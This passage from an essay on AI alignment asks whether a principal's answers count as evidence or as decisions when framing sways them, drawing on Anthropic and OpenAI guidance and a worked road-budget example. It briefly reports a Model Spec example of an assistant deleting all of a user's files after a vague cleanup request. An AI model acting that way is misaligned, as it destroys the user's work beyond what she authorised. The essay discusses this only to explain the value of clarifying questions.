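Anthropic's rules on honesty come closer to her situation. Claude should not create false impressions through deceptive framing or selective emphasis. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and respect the user's right to reach her own conclusions by her own reasoning. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone with a difficult diagnosis wants to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Claude may need to find out gently what she wants to know, which gives her some control over how Claude consults her.

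Avoiding deceptive framing doesn't settle whether Claude should give the survival rate or the death rate first, since both are true. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Similarly, an innocent habit of always giving the survival rate first could move many patients in one direction without deceiving any of them.

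OpenAI comes nearer to treating the user's answer as a decision. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what users really want. The model should help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email they might regret, and must never mistake its prediction for a decision they have made.

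Clubic describes two cases in which the user's decision settles what ChatGPT should do. In the first, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask him once whether he wants an exception, and place the order if he confirms. It doesn't have to work out which wish is the real one. In the second, ChatGPT is booking a business trip to London and must first propose limits, such as a maximum of $4,000. It may not exceed them even if doing so would serve the user's interests. The limits therefore bind ChatGPT because the user agreed to them, not because they are good evidence of what would suit him.

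Elsewhere in its guidance, OpenAI treats people's answers as evidence. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules because replies should suit each user's preferences, and that OpenAI regards the user's comments and context as evidence of those preferences. When ChatGPT helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets her correct them.

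This is good practice if she does care about predictable hours. But she may have mentioned them once because an earlier question brought them to mind. ChatGPT would then be presenting a passing remark as one of her priorities, and she may accept it because it sounds like her. Showing her the assumption lets her reject it, but also draws her attention to working hours as she reads the offers.

An instruction to ask works best when the person already has an answer to give. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files because she asked it to clean up her desktop. It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Anyone who asked this user would learn at once that she wanted to keep her files.

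Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case would be a school leaver with job offers who has never thought about what she wants from a job. Neither remembered priorities nor a request to confirm them would help her much.

### When the party asking chose the frame

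A decision loses some of its authority if whoever asked for it chose the framing that produced it. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will agree to surgery if he describes it in terms of survivors and refuse it if he describes it in terms of deaths. When he chooses the wording, he in effect chooses the treatment, and her consent adds little. If he uses one wording out of habit, he isn't trying to control her, but the wording still determines what happens to her.

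The philosopher Jason Hanna took this objection to its conclusion in 2011, arguing that when someone would consent to an act under one description but refuse it under another that is equally informative, her consent is irrelevant to whether the act is permissible. This seems too strong. Her refusal depends on the wording just as much as her consent does, so by the same reasoning it would be irrelevant too. Somebody else would then have to decide for her, and she would have less say than she had under either wording.

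More plausibly, framing weakens consent by degrees. The diner's order is still her own decision, even though the restaurant arranged the menu, because she could read every dish on it and will order again tomorrow. A patient who hears one figure, once, about an irreversible operation has a much weaker claim to have decided for herself. Framing also matters only for people whose answers it would change. If a patient gives the same answer after hearing both figures, the choice between those two wordings has not taken the decision away from her.

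The principal's answer carries even less authority when she can't follow what the options involve. A doctor can usually explain two treatments in an hour. An AI system might generate 300 possible road safety programmes, test them in a traffic model that its principal can't check, and present two. Even if she answers carefully and consistently, the system will have made most of the decision by choosing which two she saw. Asking the question both ways would not reveal this, because both versions would leave out the same 298 programmes.

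She could still decide part of the matter. The traffic forecasts have right and wrong answers, so she can leave them to the system, as patients leave surgical technique to the surgeon, but how much to spend on preventing a death is for her to decide. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a system that drops 298 programmes as inferior must apply some standard for what makes a programme better, and that standard includes a price for a life.

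### Ways to make the answer count for more

A system can tell its principal that her answer may depend on how it asked. A patient who has heard both figures and knows that they lead many people to different choices can take this into account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives as one reason for publishing rules of behaviour that people need to understand how and why AI systems treat them as they do, so that they can question it. This is also a reason to tell people how the wording of a question may affect their answers. Disclosure does not remove the influence, since the warning can make the principal distrust a sound answer, but it does let her know that she might easily have given a different one.

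The system can also leave a decision until it has to be made. This isn't possible in an emergency such as a burst appendix, but a patient with a slow-growing tumour may have months to read, talk to other patients and notice whether her view lasts. Waiting does not by itself give her a new preference, and the system must explain the drawbacks of waiting as carefully as the options.

Keeping choices reversible has a similar appeal, because if a principal can easily change her mind, it matters less that the framing swayed her the first time. But making a choice can itself change what people prefer, and Kanwal and Tran also cite studies of the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course because they have already invested in it. A contract may let a principal withdraw after a year, but by then the first year may have made her unlikely to want to.

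Finally, the principal can decide how she will be asked. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest something like this for people whose judgements developers use to train AI models. A person could choose to approve or disapprove of options, compare them in pairs, rank them, rate them roughly (such as "between 7 and 9"), or explain her view in her own words. Conitzer and colleagues want input that is natural to give and informative about people's preferences, and note that different kinds of input may lead to differently aligned systems.

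If a principal with no settled answer would pick one programme in a choice task and another in a matching task, then choosing the format amounts to choosing the programme. If she doesn't know this, she settles the programme while thinking she is only settling how to be asked. If she does know, she can pick the question based on what she wants to give weight to, and the result is more fully hers than either answer was before.

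Slovic allows for this when he suggests that people could manage their own preferences. Suppose someone with $5,600 in the bank loses a $100 bill. She can dwell on the lost $100, or she can think of herself as having $5,500, which feels much the same as $5,600. If she does the second, she has chosen a frame for her own benefit, and no one else has exercised power over her. A patient could do the same by asking her assistant to talk about survivors because she copes better that way.

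A system that asks its principal how she would like to be asked must also choose how to word that question, which starts a regress. The regress ends in practice if people have firmer views about procedure than about the options. The student who wanted to price environmental goods only on days when he felt rich evidently did, but nobody seems to have shown that people generally do.

### Two answers about one road budget

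Suppose an AI system manages a region's road budget on behalf of its director of transport. About 600 people a year die on the region's roads. The system presents the two programmes from the Israeli road safety problem, X (500 deaths a year, at $55 million) and Y (570 deaths, at $12 million), and asks the director about them in two ways:

| Question | Her answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Which programme do you favour? | X | She would pay at least $614,000 for each additional life |
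| At what yearly cost would X be exactly as good as Y? | $33 million | She would pay $300,000 for each additional life, so she should favour Y |

If the system treats her answers as evidence, it needs to know how reliable each question is. Suppose it begins with no idea which programme she prefers, and assumes that choices reveal a person's preference 80 per cent of the time and matching answers 70 per cent. Then the probability that she prefers X is

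(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63 per cent,

and it funds X. If it assumes the opposite, that choices are right 70 per cent of the time and matching answers 80 per cent, the probability falls to 37 per cent and it funds Y. An assumption about the questions therefore decides how the region spends $43 million a year. The system can usefully check for slips, such as whether she misread a figure. But her two answers do not show which question is more reliable, and if she had no preference, neither question could reveal one.

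If the system's designers take responsibility for its influence on her, the system should instead correct any false beliefs about the programmes, avoid asking only the question that favours the result it expects, and prefer plans that leave her room to change her mind. The limit on how far the system may move her again depends on the baseline. If her officials would have put the two programmes in front of her and asked her to pick, the matching question moves her away from the baseline. If they would have applied a standard value for a life, the choice question does. In either case, the limit does not determine which programme the system should fund.

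This approach also aims at the well-being of the person whose preferences the system affects. The director's well-being is irrelevant here, because the budget exists to protect people on the roads.

If her answer is a decision, the system first has to establish whether she has made one. When she said she favoured X, she may have been telling it to spend the money or only giving an opinion. Her $33 million figure was a valuation, not an authorisation. Before signing any contracts, the system should show her both answers and what they imply, tell her that many people give conflicting answers like these, and ask for her decision. If she stands by X, the system funds X, without having to account for the $33 million or keep estimating what she really wanted.

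This is the clearest instruction of the three, but it leaves several questions open. The system still has to choose how to present the conflict. "X costs $614,000 for each extra life it saves" draws attention to the money, and "Y leaves 70 people to die whom X would save" draws attention to the deaths. The system can give her both descriptions, but it has to put one first.

She may also want more time. Each month without a programme would mean about eight more deaths than under X. The system could start Y at once and let her reconsider X after a year, if the contracts allow it, but if she then chose X, about 70 more people would have died than if X had started at once. Deferring the decision or keeping it reversible also means deciding on the trade-off she finds difficult, so the system can't do either without consulting her.

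The director can't decide everything in this way. Suppose the system also has to rank 200 small schemes, such as new crossings and lower speed limits. Her decision to fund X authorises only X, whereas evidence of a preference would let the system estimate her price for a life and apply it to all 200. She could lay down a rule, for example that the system may fund any scheme costing less than $400,000 for each life saved. But to set that limit she has to name a sum of money, as in the matching question, and she may name a low one. Her choices between sample schemes may imply a higher limit. The framing of the question then influences 200 decisions instead of one, and no one has asked the drivers and pedestrians whose lives depend on those decisions.
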